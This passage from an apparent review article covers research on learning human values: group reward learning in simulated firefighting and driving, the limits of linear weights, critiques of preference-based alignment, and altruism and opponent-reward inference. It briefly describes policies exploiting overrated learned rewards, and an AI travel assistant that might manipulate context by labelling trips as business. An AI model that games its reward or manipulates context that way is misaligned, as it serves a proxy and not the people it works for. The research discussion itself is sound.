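A train traveller picks one of two routes, while a firefighter takes a series of actions. For tasks like firefighting, a group needs a policy as well as a set of weights, and the method in the 2026 study learns both.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated 15 firefighters in the world described earlier, three for each of five sets of weights. They also simulated 28 drivers, two for each of 14 sets of weights, in a world called the Multivalued Car, where a car has to reach its destination (achievement) while respecting pedestrians (safety) and avoiding bumpy roads (comfort). Each agent compared 200 pairs of trajectories on each value and 200 overall. The researchers trained the algorithm on half of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

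The full version of the algorithm first finds groups from this fixed data set. It then trains a policy that takes a set of weights as input, so one network can act for any group. As the policy improves, the algorithm regularly asks randomly chosen agents to judge pairs of the policy's recent trajectories. It uses their answers to revise the grounding, the weights and the groups. A simpler version learns the grounding and groups from the fixed data alone, then trains policies on the result. The researchers also tested PbMORL, an existing algorithm that collects feedback during training but doesn't form groups, so they assigned the agents to a set of evenly spaced weights afterwards.

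To compare policies on two values at once, researchers use the Pareto front, the set of policies that nobody can improve on one value without making them worse on the other. Hypervolume measures how close a set of policies comes to the front and how well they cover it. With two values, hypervolume is an area. For example, if one policy scores 4 and 2 on average and another scores 2 and 4, each policy's scores form a rectangle with a reference point, here (0, 0). The rectangles have an area of 8 each and overlap by 4, so the hypervolume is 12. A policy that scores below zero on either value adds nothing to the hypervolume, however well it scores on the other.

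The table shows the Firefighters results for the learned groups' policies. The last column gives the largest loss under any weights, compared with the best policy on the true front.

| Method | Held-out preferences matched | Hypervolume | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups from fixed data only | 91.5% | 0.0 | 46.7 |
| PbMORL | 92.2% | 31.4 | 1.2 |
| Groups with online feedback | 96.8% | 38.8 | 0.2 |
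| Policies trained on the true rewards | | 40.5 | 0 |

### Accurate predictions, useless policies

The version without online feedback matched 91.5% of preferences not used in training, but none of its policies scored above zero on both professionalism and proximity. An episode lasts at most 50 actions and no action scores below −1, so a loss of almost 47 points means a firefighter spent most of the episode on actions with the lowest possible score, such as evacuating an empty building.

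Both results can be true because they concern different behaviour. The held-out pairs came from the same mix of competent and random trajectories as the training pairs. But training a policy to maximise a learned reward function favours whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that nobody has compared. If the function overrates something pointless, the policy will tend to learn and repeat it. The fixed data therefore lacked coverage, meaning that they didn't include the behaviours that must be compared to learn a good policy. Online feedback helps because the agents see what the policy does and can mark it down.

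PbMORL matched less than one percentage point more of the preferences than the version without online feedback, but its policies were much better. Judged by prediction accuracy alone, the two methods would have seemed about equally good.

A hypervolume of exactly zero depends partly on the reference point. With a reference point of (−50, −50), the same bad policies would have scored above zero. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that hypervolume is sensitive to this choice. Hypervolume also reflects only loosely how much people benefit. In a water-management example in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), one round of training nearly doubled the expected benefit to users but raised hypervolume by only 30%. The largest-loss figure, which needs no reference point, confirms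 the failure in Firefighters.

In the Multivalued Car the gap was smaller. The version without online feedback matched 77.1% of held-out preferences and reached about 39% of the hypervolume of policies trained on the true rewards. With online feedback, these figures were 90.8% and 95%. PbMORL did slightly better on hypervolume, at 97%, but used more groups.

The feedback that made the difference is far more than people could give. In the settings that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list for Firefighters, the algorithm asked 11 agents about 300 pairs of trajectories every 500 steps for 200,000 steps, or about 88,000 pairs per agent, with three judgments per pair. A person who took ten seconds over each pair would need more than 240 hours. The researchers point out that their method is less demanding than PbMORL in one respect, because it asks agents only about their own preferences, not those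 of someone with arbitrary weights. They also say that real-world use will require fewer questions.

Even with all this feedback, only 47.1% of the groups' weights in Firefighters produced a policy on the true Pareto front, compared with 40.8% for PbMORL. Most of the misses were small, as the largest-loss figure shows. Sometimes two groups with different preferences got the same policy, much as different weights led to the same routes for drivers in Roadworld. The algorithm found four or five groups among the five types of firefighter, but only four to six among the 14 types of driver.

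### People who want balance

The simulated agents all rank trajectories by a weighted sum, so neither world can show what happens to someone who doesn't. Suppose that a fire chief has three plans. One scores 10 for professionalism and 0 for proximity, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 on both. With a weight of w on professionalism and 1 − w on proximity, the totals are

10w, 10(1 − w) and 4.

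One of the two weights is always at least 0.5, so one of the extreme plans has a weighted score of at least 5, and no weights select the compromise. But a chief who judges each plan by the lower of its two scores would choose the compromise, because both extreme plans score 0 by that standard.

The same thing happens in larger problems. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) explains that linear weights can't find solutions where the Pareto front curves inwards, as it does at the compromise. In an experiment reported in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), eleven different sets of weights failed to recover the whole front. Even so, many methods that look different depend on linear weights, according to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

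A value learner would also misdescribe the chief, who prefers the compromise to each extreme plan. Equal weights predict both preferences wrongly, whereas weights of 0.7 and 0.3 predict one correctly. Choosing weights by representativeness would therefore favour describing a person who wants balance as someone who cares mainly about one value.

One defence of linear weights is that policies can be random. A coin toss between the extreme plans averages 5 on both values, which beats the compromise. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that, when random policies are allowed, linear weights can reach every policy that no other policy beats on all values at once. The coin toss would satisfy a chief who cares about her brigade's averages over a year, but not one who wants balance at every fire, because at each fire the brigade would either follow procedure perfectly and neglect the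 residents or do the reverse. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) captures this difference by applying a person's standard to each complete outcome before averaging, so the coin toss scores 0 and the compromise scores 4.

Choosing a different scale also helps. If people report only which plan serves a value better, their answers place the compromise somewhere between 0 and 10 on each value. A network could score it 6 instead of 4, and equal weights would then select it. The train study allowed for this by learning the grounding and the weights together. A single set of weights matched 80.7% of choices this way, but only 75.0% when the researchers fixed the grounding first. But everyone has to share the scale, so no grounding can represent both the chief who wants balance and another who finds the two extreme plans equally good and prefers either one to the compromise. The compromise's scores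 would have to average more than 5 for the first chief and less than 5 for the second.

### When groups disagree about "safety"

Sharing a grounding causes further trouble when people use the same word for different things. In the Multivalued Car, safety means respecting pedestrians. Suppose 60% of a society use the word this way, while the other 40% mean protecting the people in the car. Suppose also that the two meanings rank half of all pairs of trips differently. The most coherent shared grounding adopts the majority's meaning. It reproduces all of the majority's judgments and half of the minority's, which gives a coherence of 0.8.

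The algorithm then uses the majority's meaning to interpret the minority's preferences. A driver who would brake less sharply for a pedestrian to protect her passengers appears to give safety a low weight, even though she may care about it more than anyone. A software agent that negotiated for her would concede on safety first.

A learner can score only 0.8 on coherence even when everybody agrees. The 28 simulated drivers had exactly the same idea of comfort, yet the best method reproduced only 74.8% of their judgments about it. With real people, researchers couldn't tell from coherence alone whether the group disagreed or the network had learned badly.

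Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that people within a society often nearly agree on what a value means, and give medicine as an example. But they recognise exceptions such as fairness, which can mean a balance of give and take or an equal distribution of work. Members of the same household could disagree about which it means.

Neither of their studies tests how common such disagreement is. In the simulations, every agent has the same grounding. In the train study, the researchers applied one set of rules to all the travellers.

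### Richer models and their costs

The obvious remedy is to let each group have its own grounding, and both studies suggest research on this. But choices alone don't show whether a group has a different idea of safety or gives it less weight, so researchers would have to ask each group directly about each value. Each group's grounding would also be based on less data, and the groups' weights would no longer be directly comparable.

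Osman and d'Inverno (2024) proposed value taxonomies, which break an abstract value into more specific concepts arranged in a hierarchy. Safety could have pedestrians' safety and passengers' safety beneath it, each with a weight that depends on the context. Two groups that disagreed about safety would then disagree about the weights instead of the meaning, and they could see exactly where they differed. But somebody has to construct the hierarchy, and avoiding this manual work is one of the main reasons for learning values from data. A larger hierarchy also has more weights to estimate.

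Context-dependent weights would suit the train travellers if the same person cares more about time on business trips and more about money on shopping trips. The model would stay readable because each context would have its own short list of weights. To estimate these weights, researchers would need several choices from each person in each context, but the Swiss data have nine choices per person in only one context. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that an AI system whose goals change with the context may have an incentive to manipulate the context. For example, a travel assistant that scores better under business weights could gain by treating more trips as business.

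A neural network could replace the weighted sum and represent the chief who wants balance, but the train study suggests that its choices might be hard to interpret. The network that matched 96.4% of choices in that study had no named values to combine, and its scores agreed with the researchers' rules for time, cost and comfort only about half the time or less, which is no better than guessing. It could predict travellers' choices but not explain them in terms of those three values. A network that combined separately learned values would keep their meanings but still lack readable weights.

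Simple non-linear formulas are easier to read. One family, called Chebyshev formulas, scores an option by its worst weighted shortfall from a target. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that a smoothed version handled inward-curving fronts better than weighted sums did, but still had trouble when the front was also broken into separate pieces.

All non-linear rules make planning harder. With a weighted sum, an agent can add up the reward of each action and ignore how it earned the total, but with a rule that rewards balance, the value of the next action depends on what has already happened. A firefighter who has so far followed procedure should now attend to the residents, while one who has attended to the residents should now follow procedure. The usual algorithms rely on adding up rewards, so they must be changed to work with these rules. *It's a matter of timescale* notes that the best policy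 generally needs both memory and random choice.

### Whether preferences and rewards can represent values

All of these remedies still assume that an algorithm can infer values from people's preferences and represent them with numbers. The assumption is widespread. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. The review collected papers that cited any of four influential works, including the one by Christiano and colleagues on learning from comparisons, so it probably overstates how much the field as a whole relies on preferences.

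Tan and colleagues make the fullest case against the assumption. They first argue that people sometimes can't rank two options because the values involved have no common measure. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If she were indifferent, a small pay rise in the richer country would make her prefer to move, but in practice she may remain just as torn.

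The comparisons in the society studies don't allow this response. An agent can only prefer one option, prefer the other or be indifferent. The model represents indifference as equal totals, so it would predict that the pay rise decides the question.

Their other main objection is that a preference doesn't include the reasons behind it. Two travellers may both choose the faster train, one because she values her time and the other because she has promised to meet a friend. They will behave differently if the friend cancels. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that preferences mix values with other signals. Promises also cause a technical problem, because a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't represent keeping a promise unless the state records that someone made it.

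Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their models name the values and score them separately before combining them. Tan and colleagues see merit in that approach but doubt that a few observable features can capture most values. To judge whether an action is helpful, for instance, we have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. A rule such as "fewer changes and a shorter headway" captures much less of what people mean by comfort than a conversation with a tired passenger would.

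They propose modelling how people make decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options on each value separately, then weighs the values against one another where she can, which may leave some options unranked, and finally decides. They leave open how an algorithm could learn all three stages from behaviour. They suggest that choices alone may not contain enough information, and that language models could supply part of the meaning of words like "helpful".

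The practical case for rewards is still good. A reward function is compact and applies to situations nobody has compared, whereas a long list of someone's preferences is little help in predicting a new choice. More flexible representations are also harder to learn. If a utility function can assign any number to any sequence of actions, then one that gives a high score to exactly what a person did, and zero to everything else, will fit every observation without predicting anything.

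Tan and colleagues accept rewards for narrow tasks without sharp moral or practical dilemmas, where people are willing to trade one value off against another. One of their examples is travel planning, with its choice between time and comfort, so their objection does not rule out the train study. Using rewards for firefighting is harder to defend on these grounds, because a firefighter who has to choose between following procedure and reaching someone trapped inside may not accept that any amount of one makes up for the other.

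## Learning altruism from people playing a cooking game

The simulated drivers and the Swiss train travellers made choices that affected nobody else. When one person's actions can help or hurt another, a learner also has to work out how much of what people do is for themselves rather than for others. Two studies have tried this with versions of Overcooked, a video game in which chefs race to cook and serve meals. One used data from 300 real people but a crude model of their motives, while the other used a more exact model that was tested only on simulated chefs.

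Carroll, Shah and colleagues adapted the cooking game Overcooked for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). In this version, the players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, and every soup earns all of them 20 points. Researchers still use the five original kitchen layouts, for example in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). They often use software in place of human partners, which causes its own problems.

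When players share a score, passing an onion to a partner also benefits the passer, so it isn't evidence of altruism. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) studied altruism by giving each player a separate score, so that helping a partner meant giving up points.

### Two unequal kitchens

Two chefs work side by side in separate kitchens. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. The left chef can leave an onion for the other on a "cooperation bridge", a square between the kitchens. Each chef earns 10 points for every soup she delivers in a 60-second round, so passing onions leaves the left chef less time to make her own soup.

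Oliveira and colleagues recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino players to share more, because earlier research had described Latinos in the US as more collectivist. The players did not know that the other chef was always a computer program.

In rounds one and three, the participant played on the easier left side. Every time the program walked past the bridge empty-handed, it called for help and an exclamation mark appeared on the bridge. In round two they swapped sides, and the program shared its onions with a randomly chosen half of the participants and never with the rest.

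### Who shared, and when

In round one, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White players shared 0.14, a gap of about one onion for every ten soups. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but it is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21, respectively). These figures imply that cultural group explained about 4% of the variation in sharing, so a player's group only weakly predicts how much she will share.

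The groups also differed in gender. Women made up 78% of the White group but only 52% of the Latino group, and men shared more than women. In their appendix, Oliveira and colleagues describe the effect of gender as twice as large as that of cultural group. The difference between the cultural groups remained significant when the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics. But they did not adjust for these when they learned each group's reward function, so the "Latino" function may partly reflect that group's larger share of men.

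Being helped had a clearer effect. Players whose partner had shared onions in round two at least doubled their rate of sharing from round one to round three, while the rate did not change significantly for players whose partner had not shared. The difference between the Latino and White players was statistically significant only in round one.

### From onions to a reward function

Oliveira and colleagues trained their algorithm on round one only. They cut each player's game into traces that start when the player picks up an onion and end when she puts it in her own pot or on the bridge. This gave 2,958 traces, of which 476 ended at the bridge.

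These numbers are hard to reconcile with the averages. The other 2,482 onions would make about 827 soups, which works out to about 0.58 shared onions per soup, far more than either group's average. The article doesn't explain the discrepancy. Players who shared onions but delivered no soup might account for some of it, because they have no ratio of shared onions to soups.

The algorithm is a form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in which a neural network calculates the reward for each situation from 18 numbers:

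- the chef's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove (six numbers)
- the direction she is facing (four)
- whether she is on one of four squares along the shortest path to the stove with an onion in her hands (four)
- whether there is an onion in her hands, in her pot, on the bridge or in her partner's hands (four)

The researchers used standard inverse reinforcement learning to learn four reward functions, one each from the Latino players, the White players, the traces that ended in sharing and the traces that ended in cooking. They scaled them so that an onion in the chef's own pot is worth 1. An onion in the partner's hands is worth 0.27 in the Latino function and 0.08 in the White one. It is worth 1 in the function learned from the sharing traces and 0 in the one learned from the cooking traces. An onion on the bridge is also worth more in the Latino function than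 in the White one.

An advantage of this method is that anyone can read these values and check whether they make sense. But the researchers chose the 18 numbers by hand and revised their choice after seeing the training results. They left out both players' scores, the time remaining and the call for help, all of which appeared on the players' screens. A reward function built from these numbers cannot represent someone who shares to even up the scores or because her partner asked.

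The 0.27 is also difficult to interpret. The article describes each trace as ending when the player puts the onion down on the bridge, before her partner could pick it up. So the partner could be holding an onion during a trace only if it had fetched one from its own store or collected an earlier gift. Oliveira and colleagues treat the value of an onion in the partner's hands as a sign of altruism, but they don't explain how that value could be inferred from traces that end at the bridge.

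### New kitchens and a donation game

If the algorithm has learned something about altruism, and not just about one kitchen, its reward functions should also work elsewhere. Oliveira and colleagues designed six new layouts. In three of them sharing an onion takes fewer steps than cooking it, in two it takes more, and in one the distances are about equal. They compared the reward functions using a sharing ratio,

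sharing ratio = average reward per step on the way to sharing / average reward per step on the way to cooking.

If steps towards the bridge have an average reward of 0.3 and steps towards the pot have an average of 0.6, the ratio is 0.5. The Latino function had a higher ratio than the White function in the original kitchen and in all six new ones.

This is weak evidence of generalisation. The ratio compares the rewards along two paths and doesn't measure how often an agent shares. Even the function learned from players who were only cooking has a ratio above zero, because both paths begin with collecting an onion. The researchers also used the same two reward functions in every kitchen, so unsurprisingly the same one came out ahead each time. They didn't have people play the new layouts, so we don't know whether Latino players would share more in those kitchens, or whether the trained agents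 would share as people do. A better test would let the agents play with new people and compare the agents' sharing with that of new Latino and White players.

The journal version includes a test that is not in an earlier preprint, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023). One agent starts with 5 units of money and a poorer agent with 2. Both lose 1 or 2 units at every step. Every 6 to 10 steps, the first agent is paid 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer one only 2. On average, the first agent earns about 1.25 units per step and loses 1.2, so it has little to spare, while the poorer agent cannot survive without help. At each step, the first agent chooses whether to donate one unit.

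To apply the learned rewards, the researchers translated the features by hand. "Onions in pot" became "I have the resource", and "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource". The first agent therefore receives 1 while it has money, plus 0.27 or 0.08 while the other agent has money, and loses 1 if it runs out. After training on these rewards, the "Latino" agent donated more often than the "White" one.

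That result follows almost directly from the larger weight. It shows that an agent can carry a weight from one task to another, but not that people who share onions also give away money. The translation could also have used the feature "agent has onion", which seems at least as close to "I have the resource" as "onions in pot" does, and which could have given a different balance between the two agents. Oliveira and colleagues recommend giving the donation game to Latino and White participants, and say that if people did not behave as the agents predict, the AI would be "culturally misaligned". They cite a study by Cronk in which Maasai men played a game about trust differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

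### Why people shared their onions

Oliveira and colleagues define altruism as acting in a way that benefits others, even when it leaves oneself worse off. Putting an onion on the bridge fits this definition whatever the player's motive. But the motive matters when somebody uses the learned rewards to predict what people will do in another situation.

Some players may have helped only because they were asked. In round one, they can behave the same way as players who notice that their partner has further to walk. In the donation game nobody asks, so they might keep their money. The experiment had no version in which the partner needed onions but stayed silent.

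Reciprocity is another possible motive. It cannot fully explain sharing in round one, because players had not yet received any help, though some may have hoped for a favour in return. It fits round three better. All the players had by then spent a round on the difficult side, so sympathy from that experience cannot explain why only those who had received help began to share more. They may have wanted to repay their partner, but they may also have learned from their partner's help that sharing was a normal way to play.

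Players could also disagree about the goal of the game. One might think sharing is part of the task because requests for help appear on a square between the two kitchens, while another might see two scores and a clock and think it is a contest, even if she would gladly help a stranger outside the game. The researchers paid participants for taking part, not for each soup, so players who shared lost points but no money. They acknowledge that the difference between the groups might change if sharing cost players money.

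The researchers didn't measure what players believed about their partner or intended by sharing, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, said in a University of Washington release (2025) that he expects the approach to scale as developers add more, and more varied, data from each culture. More games of the same kind would make each group's average more precise but leave the motives just as uncertain. Varied data could help if the variation distinguished one motive from another.

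An agent that shares at the Latino average does not represent the players who shared nothing or those who shared often. Grouping players by how they play, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did with train travellers, would fit individuals better than grouping them by ethnicity. An assistant that chose its reward function according to a user's ethnicity would be relying on a stereotype, since ethnicity explains about 4% of the variation.

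### Separating concern for others from self-interest

In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis give altruism a more exact meaning. Each agent i has intrinsic rewards rᵢ, which are what it wants for itself, and an altruism level λᵢ, which is the weight it gives to what others want. In a group of n agents, it acts to maximise

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (average of the other n − 1 agents' intrinsic rewards).

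With two chefs, this is R₁ = r₁ + λ₁r₂. A chef with an altruism level of 0 ignores her partner's rewards, and one with a level of 1 cares about them as much as her own. At −1, she wants her partner to lose as much as she wants to gain. A chef will give up 0.2 of her own reward to bring her partner 1 whenever her altruism level is above 0.2.

Both parts are unknown, and watching one pair of chefs may not be enough to separate them. Suppose a chef often passes tomatoes to a partner, who gains 1 each time. The chef might enjoy passing tomatoes, valuing each pass at 0.5 whoever receives it. Or she might get no enjoyment from it but have an altruism level of 0.5. Each pass is worth 0.5 to her either way, so she behaves the same. With a new partner who has no use for tomatoes, she will keep passing them if she enjoys it but stop if she was doing it for her partner.

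Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that this approach works in general under certain conditions. Data from a single group determine the intrinsic rewards only up to a shaping term like the one described earlier, even if the altruism levels are known. But if each agent appears in two groups, and its partners behave differently enough in them, the data determine its altruism level exactly and its intrinsic rewards up to a constant. The change of partner replaces the change of environment in Cao and colleagues' proof, because the results of a chef's actions depend on what her partner does. Forming the groups requires only one more agent than the game has players. For a two-player game, three chefs can work in all three possible pairs, so each chef appears in two.

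The proof assumes that the agents are in an equilibrium with some randomness, in which each chooses better actions more often, given what the others do. It also assumes that the researcher knows their exact policies and how random they are. Villin and Dimitrakakis admit that in practice it is hard to check whether partners differ enough, and that researchers can't freely choose ones who do.

Their practical method relaxes some of these requirements. It first estimates which policies could plausibly have produced the recorded behaviour. It then searches for combinations of intrinsic rewards and altruism levels under which each agent's policy is close to a sensible response to the others' policies. Small departures from such a response count against a combination but don't rule it out, so the agents need not be in perfect equilibrium. In tests in the preprint's appendix, the method became less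 accurate when behaviour was either very random or almost completely predictable.

### Three simulated chefs

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the method in a small kitchen with 3,420 states, where two of three simulated chefs work each shift. The first chef gets a reward of 1 for delivering soup, the second for both delivering and cooking it, and the third for cooking it. The chefs can pass each other ingredients or block the pot. They range from indifferent to slightly hostile toward one another, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0.

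The researchers recorded 1,000 trajectories, either all from one pair or divided among the three pairs. They then replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards, and set its altruism towards the remaining chef to levels from −8 to 8. The remaining chef pursued only his own true rewards. The last column of the table compares his results with those he would get with an AI partner that knew the true rewards. The researchers scaled all errors so that random guessing would have an error of 1.

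| Method | Error in altruism | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the remaining chef's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| New method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL (an existing method), one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

Using three pairs instead of one reduced every error by about 90% or more with the same total amount of data. The AI could be a helpful partner even though none of the recorded chefs had been, because once the researchers had learned what each chef wanted, they could raise the weight it gave its partner's rewards.

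With MAMQL, raising that weight did not make the remaining chef better off, and sometimes made him worse off. An AI partner that works hard to benefit someone can harm them if it is wrong about what benefits them. The onion experiment carries the same risk because the learned rewards describe what the players gave their partner, not what the partner wanted.

The altruism estimates may be less precise than the table suggests. The method considered levels from −5 to 5. If "random guessing" means picking a level from that range, a squared error of 0.008 on this scale corresponds to a typical mistake of about 0.3, which is larger than the range of the chefs' true levels. The method would then have shown that no chef was very generous or very hostile, but not which chef was the most hostile. Its success with the AI partner depended more on the intrinsic rewards, because the researchers set the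 partner's altruism themselves.

### Richer data or a richer model

The simulated chefs also supplied far more evidence than people could. The data set contained a million steps, in trajectories of 1,000 steps each. At one step per second, each of the three chefs would have to work for about 185 hours to produce this much data. By contrast, Oliveira and colleagues trained their reward functions on one minute of play per person.

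The people in the cooking game played with a scripted partner that never adapted to them, which avoided some of the difficulty of interaction. An algorithm could treat the partner as part of the kitchen, without modeling what each chef expected of the other. Two people playing together would adapt to each other, which would make a method like the one tested on the simulated chefs more useful.

But the onion experiment casts doubt on a central assumption of Villin and Dimitrakakis's method, that an agent is equally altruistic toward every partner. In round three, people shared more if their partner had helped them, and the help very likely caused this, because the researchers assigned the helpful partners at random. If altruism depends on how a partner has behaved, observing a chef with a second partner provides new evidence but also adds an unknown, her altruism toward that partner. The chef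 who stops passing tomatoes may have discovered that her new partner has no use for them, or she may be less altruistic toward him.

The method also assumes that agents know what the others want, which is more plausible for colleagues than for strangers who meet online for three minutes. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge both simplifications and suggest letting altruism depend on what has happened so far. That would represent reciprocity, but the algorithm would have to estimate more from the same data.

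A new version of the onion experiment could test these assumptions on people by having each person play with several partners who differ in whether they need onions and whether they call for help. If a player gave onions only to partners who needed them, whether or not they called, concern for their results would explain her behavior better than obedience or a habit of using the bridge. If her generosity still depended on whether a partner had helped her before, a single altruism level would not describe her.

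## Inferring what an opponent wants from how it plays

Wildlife rangers have to infer what poachers want from where they hunt, but poachers choose those places partly in response to patrols and move when the patrols change. A reward function that explains past poaching is therefore useful only if it also predicts how poachers will respond to patrols that nobody has tried yet.

In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) worked out when observations of an opponent support such predictions. They also developed a method for collecting better observations and tested it on a simulated national park.

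### Leaders and followers

The model is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The rangers lead by deciding how often to use each patrol. The poachers know these frequencies, perhaps from watching the park for a while, but not which patrol will go out on a given day.

The follower chooses as drivers do in the maximum-entropy model, so better options are more likely but not certain. Let μ(a) be the probability that the leader takes action a, and r(a, b) the follower's reward for option b when the leader does so. The follower's average reward for option b is then

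r̄(b) = Σ μ(a) r(a, b), summed over the leader's actions,

and the probability of choosing b is

P(b) = exp(η r̄(b)) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. This rule is known as a softmax. The number η is the follower's response sensitivity. At zero the follower chooses at random, and at high values it almost always takes the best option.

The rangers estimate r and choose the patrols that would be best if their estimate were right. Bergerault and colleagues judge the estimate by how well those patrols do against poachers with the true reward. The loss, which they call Stackelberg sub-optimality, is the rangers' result with the best possible patrols minus their result with the chosen patrols.

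Strategic identifiability requires only that the leader could use the data to find a nearly optimal policy, so the rangers don't need to know r exactly. If every hunting ground were worth 5 more to the poachers, they would hunt in the same places, so an estimate that missed the 5 wouldn't make the rangers' policy any worse.

### Two rewards that fit the same data

Suppose rangers can patrol a clearing on foot or by car to keep poachers out of it, and poachers can hunt there or in the forest. Poachers who fear foot patrols value the forest 2 more than the clearing when the rangers come on foot, and value the two places equally when the rangers come by car. For poachers who fear cars, the two cases are swapped. The gains from choosing the forest against foot and car patrols are therefore (2, 0) for the first type and (0, 2) for the second. Both types have a response sensitivity of 1. The table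 shows how often each type hunts in the forest.

| Rangers' policy | Poachers who fear foot patrols | Poachers who fear cars |
|---|---|---|
| Half on foot, half by car | 73% | 73% |
| Always on foot | 88% | 50% |
| Always by car | 50% | 88% |

Against the even mix of patrols, the forest is better by 1 on average for both types of poacher, so 73% of either type stay out of the clearing. With ten years of records from these patrols, the rangers could estimate that share very precisely but still couldn't tell which type the park has. They need to know because if they switch to foot patrols and the poachers fear cars, the share who stay out of the clearing falls to 50%.

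A short trial of foot patrols would probably show what the poachers fear. Out of 20 hunting trips, the rangers could expect about 18 to the forest if the poachers fear foot patrols and about 10 if they fear cars. By changing their patrols, rangers can create the second environment that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's proof requires.

Rangers who always patrolled on foot would also be unable to distinguish two types of poachers. The first type fears cars. The second, with gains of (0, −2), finds cars so easy to hear and avoid that it prefers the clearing when the rangers drive. Both types would split their trips evenly between the forest and the clearing, but the rangers should drive against the first type and walk against the second.

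Bergerault and colleagues prove that every fixed policy can have such a blind spot. For any mix of two leader actions, they construct two follower rewards that produce identical behaviour against that mix but call for opposite leader policies. In their example the leader gets 1 whenever the follower takes a particular option and 0 otherwise. If an algorithm sees only responses to the fixed mix, it cannot guarantee a loss of at most

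c = ⅓ × (exp(η) / (1 + exp(η)) − ½)

with a probability above one half, however many observations it has. For a response sensitivity of 1, c is 0.077, or about 8 percentage points in how often the follower does what the leader wants.

This is a worst case, and a fixed policy can be enough when the follower has many options. If the researcher knows η, the relative frequency of two options gives one equation about the follower's reward. The clearing example has four unknown rewards, one for each combination of patrol and hunting ground, but only one equation. A poacher who chooses among 23 places gives 22 equations, which may well determine a reward function with three unknown weights.

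### Choosing patrols that reveal more

The leader can address this by choosing policies partly for what the follower's responses will reveal. Bergerault and colleagues assume that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the weights that make the follower's past choices most probable, selects the leader policy expected to give the most new information about the weights, and records one response from the follower.

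To measure information it uses a standard statistical quantity, the Fisher information, which for this model is

η² × covariance of the features of the follower's chosen option

with the features averaged over the leader's policy. A patrol policy is informative when it leaves the poachers torn between places whose features differ. In the clearing example, even patrols carry information only about the sum of the two gains. After many of them the rangers would know that the gains add up to 2 but not how they divide, and the algorithm would select patrols entirely on foot or entirely by car.

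The same quantity limits the leader's loss from errors in the weights. Bergerault and colleagues prove that this loss is small if the errors would hardly change the follower's choices under both the truly best policy and the one the leader picks. The algorithm therefore doesn't use observations to learn parts of the reward that don't affect behaviour.

Even well-chosen policies can't make learning fast. For d of at least 32 and at least 4d observations, there is a game in which any algorithm has, for at least one possible follower reward, an expected loss of at least

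(R / 44) × √(d / K)

where K is the number of observations and R is the largest reward the leader can get. With 32 features and 128 observations this is about 1.1% of R, which is not much. The square root is more of an obstacle, because halving the bound takes four times as many observations. The loss of the active algorithm shrinks at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors, so no other method could improve much on how it scales with the amount of data.

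### A simulated national park

The test uses a model of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, taken from GUARD, a collection of security games for comparing algorithms. The model is based on recorded elephant movements and represents the park as a five-by-five grid with 23 accessible places. The rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules of ten steps each, and the poachers choose one of the 23 places to hunt.

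Three features describe each combination of patrol and hunting ground: the fraction of the ground that the patrol covers, the ground's value to a poacher, and the product of the two. Their true weights are 0, 1 and −2/3, so a ground is worth its full value to a poacher when it is unpatrolled and a third of that when a patrol covers it completely.

Bergerault and colleagues compared the active algorithm with two that choose patrols at random, one only at the start and the other in every round. They also compared it with three that learn from a fixed expert who plays an equilibrium. They ran each algorithm 50 times, with up to 1,600 observed poacher actions.

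During training, the rangers aimed to minimize the poachers' reward. The active algorithm did about as well at this as the strongest rival, which fitted the same kind of model to poachers' responses to an expert's patrols. The active algorithm's advantage was clearer when the researchers reused the learned rewards, without new observations, for ten other aims that prioritized different parts of the park. It also did better than the two methods that chose patrols at random.

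The fixed expert's good performance is consistent with the impossibility result, because this park has 23 hunting grounds and only three unknown weights. Active choice matters more when informative policies are rare. In another simulated game, only one of the leader's actions affected the follower's reward. The active algorithm quickly learned the follower's reward while random choice did not, and the gap widened as the number of uninformative actions grew.

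### What the rangers would have to know

The geography is realistic, but the poachers unrealistically follow the softmax formula exactly. The algorithm is also given the three features that determine their choices. If real poachers also cared about the distance to a road, the algorithm would attribute the effect to coverage or value.

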